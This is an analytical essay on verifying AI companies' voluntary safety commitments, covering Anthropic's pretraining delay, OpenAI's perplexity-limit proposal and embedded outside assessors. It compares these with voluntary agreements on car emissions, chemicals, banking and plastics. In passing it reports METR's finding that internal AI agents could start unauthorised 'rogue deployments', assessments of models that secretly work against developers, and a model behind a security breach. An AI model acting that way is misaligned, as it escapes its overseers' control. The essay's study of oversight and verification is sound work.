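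*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay on Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original date for pretraining and won't see when it starts. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November, so customers had not yet gone without new products. However, the essay also cites the document Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, in which the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in such a document carries legal risks, and the essay accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

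The filing also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei announced it in his essay, so the decision can't have been a response to OpenAI's proposals for common limits in late November. Investors did not obviously punish the company. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although Tech Trenches points out that the stock was joining major indexes, which forced some funds to buy it. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay will hurt Anthropic mainly next year, when a rival may release a better model first.

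Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's answer would show whether he objects only to stopping alone, which an agreement could address, or would oppose a pause even if China and every other competitor joined.

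#### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI has focused on finding a limit that all companies could share. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they can better understand and monitor AI. He wanted to define the level partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is

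L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

where N is the number of pieces of text in the test and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). At about 0.76, a newer model began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further major advances between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece has risen from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47%, and the expected advances would come at around 50%.

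A number like this suits a joint promise because companies could not satisfy it with a vague word like "robust", and each could see how close it was to the limit before reaching it. But Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses. Developers train and test their models on different text, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so rivals can't directly compare their scores with its own. Models can also become more capable by reasoning at length before they answer, which does not lower their perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

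Pachocki also did not specify what developers would have to achieve before crossing the limit, or who would check, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted. OpenAI partly answered the first question eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that the requirement for passing the first threshold should concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI still gave no figure for the threshold and conceded that applying any shared standard would take "some degree of judgment".

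OpenAI made a small concession by publishing its perplexity figures, because they show competitors how much progress it has made. It has proposed that companies make a conditional commitment, but so far it has not itself committed to stopping at a given perplexity if Google and Anthropic do the same.

#### Who has to agree

Any such arrangement would need Google's participation. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August, told the Financial Times in late November that "being at the frontier is priority zero". He said AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that Google would keep people in charge of the process for fear of losing control. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) does not mention him offering to slow down if others did. Google could still support common limits, since its own safety framework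 rests partly on the idea that some safeguards work only if everyone adopts them, but Kavukcuoglu gave rivals little reason to expect that support.

Tech Trenches describes an earlier pledge by Anthropic, from June, to slow down if every competitor did too. The essay calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one competitor will always refuse, which is the main weakness of requiring everyone to agree. A promise that took effect once, for example, three of the five leading companies had joined would be harder to dismiss, but those three would have to accept being slower than the other two.

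## What verification does to the choice between keeping, revising and breaching

Verification means any way for outsiders to establish whether a company kept a commitment. A company that offers to slow down if its rivals do needs verification to know whether they have, and staff, customers and legislators need it to know when to punish a broken promise. Verification affects how often outsiders detect a breach, and also whether a company that no longer wants to keep a promise revises it openly or breaches it quietly.

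### Detection and the price of revising

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A company makes a promise without knowing how much it will lose by keeping it. The loss turns out to be anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. The company can keep the promise, revise it openly or breach it quietly. An open revision brings a loss of 3, from criticism and reduced trust. A breach brings a loss of 10 if outsiders detect it and nothing if they don't, so if they detect it with probability p, the expected loss is 10p. The company chooses the option with the smallest expected loss.

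If p is 0.2, a breach costs 2 on average, less than a revision, so the company never revises. It keeps the 20% of promises that cost less than 2 and quietly breaches the other 80%. If p rises to 0.5, a breach costs 5 on average, more than a revision, so the company keeps 30% of its promises and openly revises the other 70%.

Now suppose critics become less forgiving, so that the penalty for a revision rises to 6. With p still at 0.5, breaching carries a lower expected penalty than revising, so the company keeps half its promises and quietly breaches the other half. If p then rises to 0.9, the company keeps 60% of its promises and revises 40%.

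| Cost of revising | Chance of detection | Kept | Openly revised | Quietly breached | Revisions and breaches that outsiders learn of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 0.9 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

Better detection therefore mostly turns breaches into revisions at first. When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, breaches disappear, but the share of promises the company keeps rises by only 10 percentage points. To an outsider, the company seems much less reliable, because the share of promises it is known to have abandoned rises from 16% to 70%. If companies start asking to change their commitments soon after auditors arrive, the audits may be working.

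At a detection rate of 0.5, making revision more expensive does raise the share of promises the company keeps, from 30% to 50%. But the company breaches the rest, and outsiders never learn about half of those breaches. An undetected breach is worse than an open revision of the same promise, because people go on relying on a safeguard that no longer exists. For example, a rival may keep running expensive tests that it thinks everyone else is running.

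If revising a promise carries a penalty of r, the share of promises the company keeps is the smaller of p and r/10. When detection is poor, a harsher penalty doesn't raise that share. At p = 0.2, the company keeps 20% of its promises whether the penalty is 3 or 6. Once detection is good, improving it further helps only if the penalty also rises. Critics who want companies to keep more promises should therefore improve detection first and only then become harsher about revisions.

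A heavier penalty for breaches could in theory make up for poor detection, but nobody can set one for a voluntary promise, because the penalty consists mostly of other people's reactions. It would also have to be much heavier. The media covered only three of the 88 missed emissions targets that Jiang and colleagues studied. At that rate of detection, the penalty for a breach would have to be more than 88, instead of 10, for a company to prefer a revision with a penalty of 3.

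In the example, the company switches from breaching to revising all at once, when p passes r/10, because r is the same for every revision. In reality, some revisions are easier to defend than others and some managers dislike deceiving people, so the change would be more gradual. The decision also depends on the company's own estimate of p, so an audit it expects next year can affect its behaviour now.

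### What the scores count

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well companies had kept their Biden-era promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' wording. They then looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, on each of the 16 signatories.

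The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024, a year after the first companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety, had the six highest scores. At least one company scored 100% on six of the eight commitments.

The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, averaging 17% on three questions about cybersecurity for weights, programmes to detect insider threats and limits on which staff have access. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

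These scores measure what companies disclosed, not whether they kept their commitments. A company got a point if the researchers found enough documentation from the company itself, and they excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company that protected its weights well without saying so would score zero, while one that described a security programme and later abandoned it could still get the point. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so silence about the others did not breach them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but still think it fair to judge companies by what they disclose, because the promises were public and companies could probably say more without harming their security or business.

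It is also unclear how much some companies had promised. The first seven signatories' commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available. For the companies that signed that September, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than their own best. A company that never built such a model could argue that the commitments never applied to it. Wang and colleagues also point out that it is odd to ask companies that mostly don't develop models to protect model weights.

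As with the treaties that Downs and colleagues studied, a good score doesn't show that the promise made any difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did to meet it and whether they changed their behaviour.

Other scores have similar limits. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, although OpenAI had said the data came from the public internet, partner companies, users and its own trainers. A zero can therefore mean that a company answered vaguely rather than refused to answer.

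Grading a safety framework measures what the text requires, which may be more or less than what the company does. In 2024, such a grade would have overstated OpenAI's safety practice, since AI Lab Watch reported that the company was ignoring its promise of independent audits. By November 2026, OpenAI had tightened its practice without rewriting the framework, so a grade would have understated it.

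### Some promises are easier to check than others

Anyone can check whether a company published something by the date it promised. That is how the Midas Project caught xAI missing its deadline for a safety framework, and why readers can follow Anthropic's progress on its Roadmap goals, which the company grades itself. Judging whether a published document is any good is harder.

Promises to test models are harder to check, because outsiders need access to the model to know whether the tests were thorough. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. Readers can have some confidence in what METR reported, but they can't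 know what it might have written if it hadn't needed OpenAI's approval.

Outside testers also tend to start from what the company tells them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about the capabilities and safeguards of the company's models. Such assessments are useful for catching a false claim, but less useful for finding a problem the company has not mentioned.

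In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which METR had more non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which the agents would operate without permission, but could not make these deployments very hard to stop. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

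Security promises are even harder to verify. A company has good reason not to publish details that would help thieves, which may explain part of the 17% average in the White House study. Outsiders often learn that security was inadequate only after it fails, as with the Hugging Face breach. An auditor could inspect the controls and publish a conclusion without the details. The auditors that the White House accord requires might do this.

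#### A fifth of the computing power

Promises about how a company will use its resources can be the hardest to check. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It created a team for this, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

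OpenAI's pledge is hard to interpret. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It had then promised alignment research 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI later used 500 units a year, those 5 would be 1% of the total. Someone who remembered the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's compute" would have expected 100 a year.

Other parts of the promise were just as uncertain. "Secured" might or might not include chips OpenAI had ordered but not received. Alignment research might include training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, or it might include only work on much more advanced systems. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could have argued in 2024 that it would provide the computing power later, through other teams.

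Outsiders did not know how much computing power OpenAI had or how much of it the team used. The reports that OpenAI broke its promise therefore rely on former insiders' accounts, and nobody could have checked a denial either. An auditor with OpenAI's records of which jobs ran on its computers could probably have settled the matter fairly quickly, after agreeing with the company on what to count. GovAI's suggestion that Anthropic promise a minimum level of spending on safety would be similarly hard to verify without such an auditor.

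The illustration predicts that a company will breach a burdensome promise without revising it when outsiders have so little chance of detecting the breach. If the reports are right, OpenAI did roughly that.

### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

A reviewer may have to take much of what a developer says on trust. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, it had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith. It acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer who tried to game the review.

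Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for a reader to meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, the staff member responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the public version omits too much. A review that the Trust requests may be private.

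Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. In July 2026, it found that Opus 5 was not, so a report on that model would not have required a review, however much Anthropic redacted. GovAI criticised the conditions for requiring a review as narrow. Anthropic replies that no established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews, and calls the practice an experiment. GovAI thinks the company could help to create them, for example by committing to work with such organisations.

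Once a review begins, the terms are fairly strong. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic may redact only where the law requires it or where it would otherwise lose a legal right. It asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning, any disagreements and whether its redactions were reasonable. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

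Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve the choice. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and their superiors may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic wants reviewers with reason to be candid, and it rules out teams whose success depends entirely on working with companies like itself. The policy doesn't state who pays the reviewers.

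Another provision comes closer to checking whether Anthropic keeps its promises. About once a year, the company commissions an outside reviewer to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find, for instance, that a report was late, but doesn't assess whether its conclusions were correct. Anthropic does not promise to publish the result.

Employees may be better placed than any reviewer to notice a quiet breach. Anthropic lets them report possible violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and updates its board on the reports every quarter. If a report proves correct and the safety risk is material, Anthropic must notify the board but only "may" tell the public. The reporting process therefore makes the board more likely to learn of a breach, but has less effect on how customers and legislators react, because they may not be told.

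### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Two months earlier, Altman had promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI was now offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

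| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Agreed questions, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run; a broader study of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and a handful of models |
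| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will be able to query unfinished models and see the rewards those models received in training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because providing it is technically infeasible, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

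This is a large improvement on the investigation after the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers had only two days at OpenAI at first and six in total. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

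#### What the assessors may publish

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rules for Apollo's two planned reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not a finding it simply dislikes. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

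Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a similar arrangement. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The right to report refusals is valuable because OpenAI can't refuse an assessor's request for information without drawing attention to the gap. But an assessor can only ask for information it knows exists, and readers can't always tell whether a refusal protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result.

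Transluce also cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased model was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model now, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

Transluce can also go to that committee if it objects to a redaction or a refusal of access. It first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI and can then take it to the company's executives and the committee. If that doesn't resolve the problem, it can approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is still part of the organisation being assessed.

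#### Who chooses and who pays

OpenAI chose the four organisations. It also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce and its staff are not accepting payment for the pilot, though OpenAI is paying for computing power and providing equipment and office space.

Refusing payment removes an obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. The two organisations plan to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, so Transluce has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Goodfire's position is more awkward. thezvi says its project closely resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which may be evidence of its independence.

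Elon Musk has suggested that leading AI companies instead test each other's models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A rival would have good reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them. OpenAI would be even less willing to show its source code to Google than to a non-profit.

#### Whether this is what Altman promised

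The assessors' access falls short of what Altman described, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

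That rule could discourage the people most likely to know about a hidden problem. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outsiders. thezvi thinks the firings, justified or not, may make other employees more cautious. One of the fired researchers, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

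OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It calls these agreements a first phase. Altman set no date for full access, so OpenAI has not clearly broken his promise. But the company presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and thezvi noticed that it did not mention Altman's pledge. If the access never improves, OpenAI will have replaced his promise with a weaker one without announcing a revision.

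thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may reveal a good deal about how its models behave, but an assessor studying one training run has no particular reason to notice that OpenAI skipped a promised test of another model. The chance of detecting that kind of breach has probably risen only a little. Even when an assessor does find a problem, nothing in the published terms obliges OpenAI to fix it. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants mandatory repairs and a way to tell affected outsiders when a model fails a safety check.

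## What voluntary agreements in other industries show

Some voluntary promises in older industries have already ended, so we can see how they turned out. European car makers promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions, American manufacturers to release fewer toxic chemicals, banks to finance fewer emissions, and consumer goods companies to use less wasteful packaging. A common explanation is that companies make such promises in the hope of avoiding a law, which suggests they will keep them only while a law is likely.

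### Promising to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett developed this explanation in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, people who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which takes time and money. Firms can make a law less worth lobbying for by acting first.

Suppose a law would cut pollution by 50 units, each worth 1 to the public, and lobbying for it costs 20. If firms do nothing, the public lobbies for the law and gains 30 after paying for the lobbying. But if firms have already cut 30 units, the law would add only 20, which just covers the cost of lobbying, so the public has no reason to lobby. Firms then cut 30 units instead of 50, and the public gains 30 either way.

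Firms in this example cut 50 − C, where C is the cost of lobbying. When lobbying costs 40, a cut of 10 is enough to prevent a law. When it costs more than 50, nobody will lobby and firms cut nothing. Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American records of toxic releases. They took larger memberships in conservation groups as a sign that a law was more likely, and found larger cuts in states where those groups had more members.

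In the model, firms make the cut before the public decides whether to lobby. A firm that only promises to make a cut in ten years can get the same benefit if people believe the promise, and can reconsider once the pressure has passed. The model also predicts that firms will do less if passing a law becomes harder, whatever they promised earlier.

### European car makers

In 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from about 185 in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers later promised to reach the same level by 2009.

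In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission announced that it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress towards it, unless the failure was due to factors for which ACEA was not responsible. The Commission and ACEA also agreed to adjust the promise in good faith if its assumptions proved wrong.

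The target applied to ACEA's members as a group. The World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* noted that the burden would probably fall unevenly on the companies, but that the public could not see how. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that this kind of arrangement is fragile because the whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

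The measurements were good. Manufacturers tested cars by an official procedure, governments collected the data, and the European Commission reported on progress every year. These are the averages for each association's new cars, in grams per kilometre, from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010):

| Manufacturers | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
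|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 157.0 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| Japanese | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 159.5 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| Korean | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 161.1 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

ACEA beat its interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, but the target was too easy to give much warning. It required a cut of 15 to 20 grams in the first eight years and left 25 to 30 for the last five. Manufacturers could therefore be on schedule in 2003 and still have to cut emissions at least twice as fast afterward. Instead they slowed down, and by 2006 the average had fallen by less than 3 more grams.

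Someone inside the Commission told Just Auto anonymously that European manufacturers would miss the target "by a little bit" and reach 145 to 148 grams in 2008. The source said this was common knowledge at the Commission but "politically incorrect" to say. The actual figure was higher, at 152.3 grams, and the manufacturers had achieved roughly 70% of the cut they promised.

In February 2007, nearly two years before the deadline, the European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* said that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" and announced that binding limits would follow. Cars had become more efficient, but they had also become much bigger and more powerful. The Commission proposed a law that December, and the EU adopted it in April 2009. The Commission did not publish its final evaluation of the voluntary targets until November 2010,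 so waiting for a definite failure would have delayed the law by several years.

The law was itself a compromise. The EU had wanted new cars to average 120 grams by 2012. The Commission planned to reach 130 through better engines and the rest through other measures, such as more efficient tyres and biofuels. The final law applied the 130-gram limit to 65% of new cars in 2012 and to all of them only in 2015. By 2010 the Commission thought it unlikely that the EU would reach 120 on time.

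European manufacturers cut emissions much faster once a law was coming. The average fell by 4.7 grams in 2008 and 7.2 in 2009, compared with less than 2 a year from 2000 to 2007. The Commission thought manufacturers might have started preparing for the new limits. It also attributed part of the drop to the financial crisis, which changed which cars people bought, and perhaps to government payments for scrapping old cars. The same factors also helped the Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who had an extra year and came very close to their target.

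### American chemicals

#### A target met early

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The programme was called 33/50 because it aimed to cut releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies set their own goals and faced no penalty if they dropped out. Those that did well could expect a certificate and some publicity.

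A separate law already required factories to report their toxic releases, so measurement didn't depend on the programme. According to EPA (1999), releases had fallen 40% by 1992 and reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. In the year after the programme ended, they fell another 11%, while releases of other reported chemicals hardly changed.

It is much harder to tell how much of this the programme caused. Releases had already fallen by 15% before it began. The largest percentage cut was in an ozone-depleting solvent that the United States was phasing out under the Montreal Protocol, though releases of the chemicals that do not deplete ozone also fell by half.

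Companies that joined cut their releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, while other companies cut theirs by 40%. This looks like a success for the programme until we separate the years before it started:

| Period | Companies that joined | Companies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 1990, before the programme | 20% cut | 7% cut |
| 1990 to 1995 | 55% cut | 36% cut |

The companies that joined were already cutting their releases almost three times as fast as the others. The programme may have helped them make further cuts, or it may mostly have attracted companies that would have made those cuts anyway.

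Because the baseline was 1988, companies could also count cuts they had made before they pledged anything. The EPA could check the pledges of 779 companies, and 593 met or exceeded their goals. By 1990, those 593 had achieved almost half of the total cut they later pledged. The other 186 companies pledged to cut 54 million pounds and managed 14 million, all of it before the programme began. Their releases rose slightly while the programme was running.

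GAO, a congressional watchdog, raised a more basic doubt at the time, pointing out in *More Reliable Source Reduction Data Needed* that the EPA could not tell whether companies reported less waste because they had improved, produced fewer goods or changed how they estimated their waste.

Later statistical studies disagree about the effect of joining. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that the programme led to significant cuts. But Innes and Sam (2008) report in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* that a 2007 study argued the effect disappears after allowing for changes over time that affected all firms.

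*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) compared 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 firms that had all joined the programme. Some facilities had made their own commitment, while others had left it to their parent company. Dirtier facilities were more likely to commit, but making a commitment was not associated with lower releases. However, a parent company could keep its promise by cutting releases at any of its facilities. If joining improved all of them equally, the comparison would not detect it. Another study, which included facilities of firms that had not joined, did find that facilities with a commitment cut their releases more.

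EPA (2016) calls the evidence on national voluntary programmes mixed and notes that any comparison of participants with non-participants can hide the effect of a threatened law. If participants cut pollution because they fear the law, non-participants probably fear it too, so both groups will improve.

#### A programme without a target

The chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, had no deadline. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much.

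Members assessed themselves each year and sent the results to the association. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far companies may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They collected data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then calculated

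R = E − E*

where E is a facility's weighted emissions and E* is what they would expect from a facility of its size in the same line of business. A positive R means that the facility is dirtier than similar ones. Averaging these scores across a firm's facilities shows how well it manages pollution, without penalising it for being large or for making products that are dirty to produce.

Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The slower improvement is less certain, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, although that method can detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were more confident that members had not improved faster.

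The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and it improved faster after 1990 than before. But members of Responsible Care improved no faster than they had before the programme began. This may be because the programme turned critics' attention towards companies outside it. If so, joining gave poor performers some protection, which would also explain why dirtier firms joined.

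King and Lenox suggested that well-informed outsiders with the power to impose penalties might be needed. The association adopted part of this idea, requiring every member from 2005 to obtain certification from an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

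Certification may have had an effect too small to detect, but these results make King's later verdict seem generous. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he cites a government report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". A likely reason for the disappointing results is that certifiers checked whether companies followed the required procedures for managing safety and pollution, so a company could pass without reaching any particular level of emissions.

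The same could happen under the White House accord, because its milestones don't require companies to make their models safer by any stated amount.

### The banks' climate alliance

In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with the support of the United Nations. They promised to bring their financed emissions, meaning those of the companies they lend to and invest in, to net zero by 2050. Each bank also had 18 months after joining to set targets for 2030 or sooner, based on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Each bank calculated and published its own figures. By 2024 the alliance had more than 140 members.

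It then fell apart in less than a year:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves |
| 20 December 2024 | Wells Fargo leaves |
| 31 December 2024 | Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley leaves |
| 7 January 2025 | JPMorgan leaves |
| Later in January 2025 | Canada's six largest banks leave |
| March 2025 | Several large Japanese banks leave |
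| April 2025 | The remaining members drop the requirement to base targets on 1.5°C |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC leaves, followed by Barclays and UBS |
| 27 August 2025 | The alliance suspends its activities and proposes to stop having members |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance announces that members have voted to close it |

The members loosened the rules only after most of the large North American banks had left. The new rules required them to aim for warming "well below" 2°C and only to strive for 1.5°C. If the change was meant to keep the remaining banks, it failed, since three of Europe's largest left within four months.

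This looks like the chain of departures in the example of the six companies that stop testing. Barclays gave nearly that reason when it left, saying that with most global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. But banks may also have left around the same time because they were responding to the same political change.

The 2030 targets were still five years away when Goldman Sachs left the alliance, so an approaching deadline can't explain the timing. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election a month earlier, which made a new federal climate law very unlikely. Republican officials had been investigating the largest American banks' membership since 2022, and some politicians argued that such alliances broke competition law, so staying in had become a legal risk in the United States.

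Most of the American banks that left the alliance said they would continue their own climate work, but Wells Fargo dropped its targets for financed emissions in February 2025, about ten weeks after leaving.

### Plastic packaging

The Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity, and the UN Environment Programme launched the Global Commitment on plastics in October 2018. Companies that signed aimed to make all their plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable by 2025. They also set their own targets for using recycled plastic and, later, for using less new plastic. They reported to the Foundation every year, and it published the results.

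The annual reports showed early on that companies were falling behind. In November 2022, the Foundation said most would probably miss the 2025 target for reusable, recyclable or compostable packaging. By 2023, recycled plastic made up about 14% of the packaging of signatory brands and retailers, up from about 5% in 2018. Their combined target for 2025 was 26%.

Several of the largest companies then revised their targets:

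| Company and date of change | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Unilever, April 2024 | Halve the use of new plastic by 2025 | Cut it by 30% by 2026 and 40% by 2028 |
| Coca-Cola, December 2024 | 50% recycled material in packaging by 2030 | 35% to 40% by 2035 |
| Coca-Cola, December 2024 | Collect the equivalent of every bottle and can it sells by 2030 | 70% to 75% by 2035 |
| PepsiCo, May 2025 | 50% recycled plastic by 2030 | At least 40% by 2035 |

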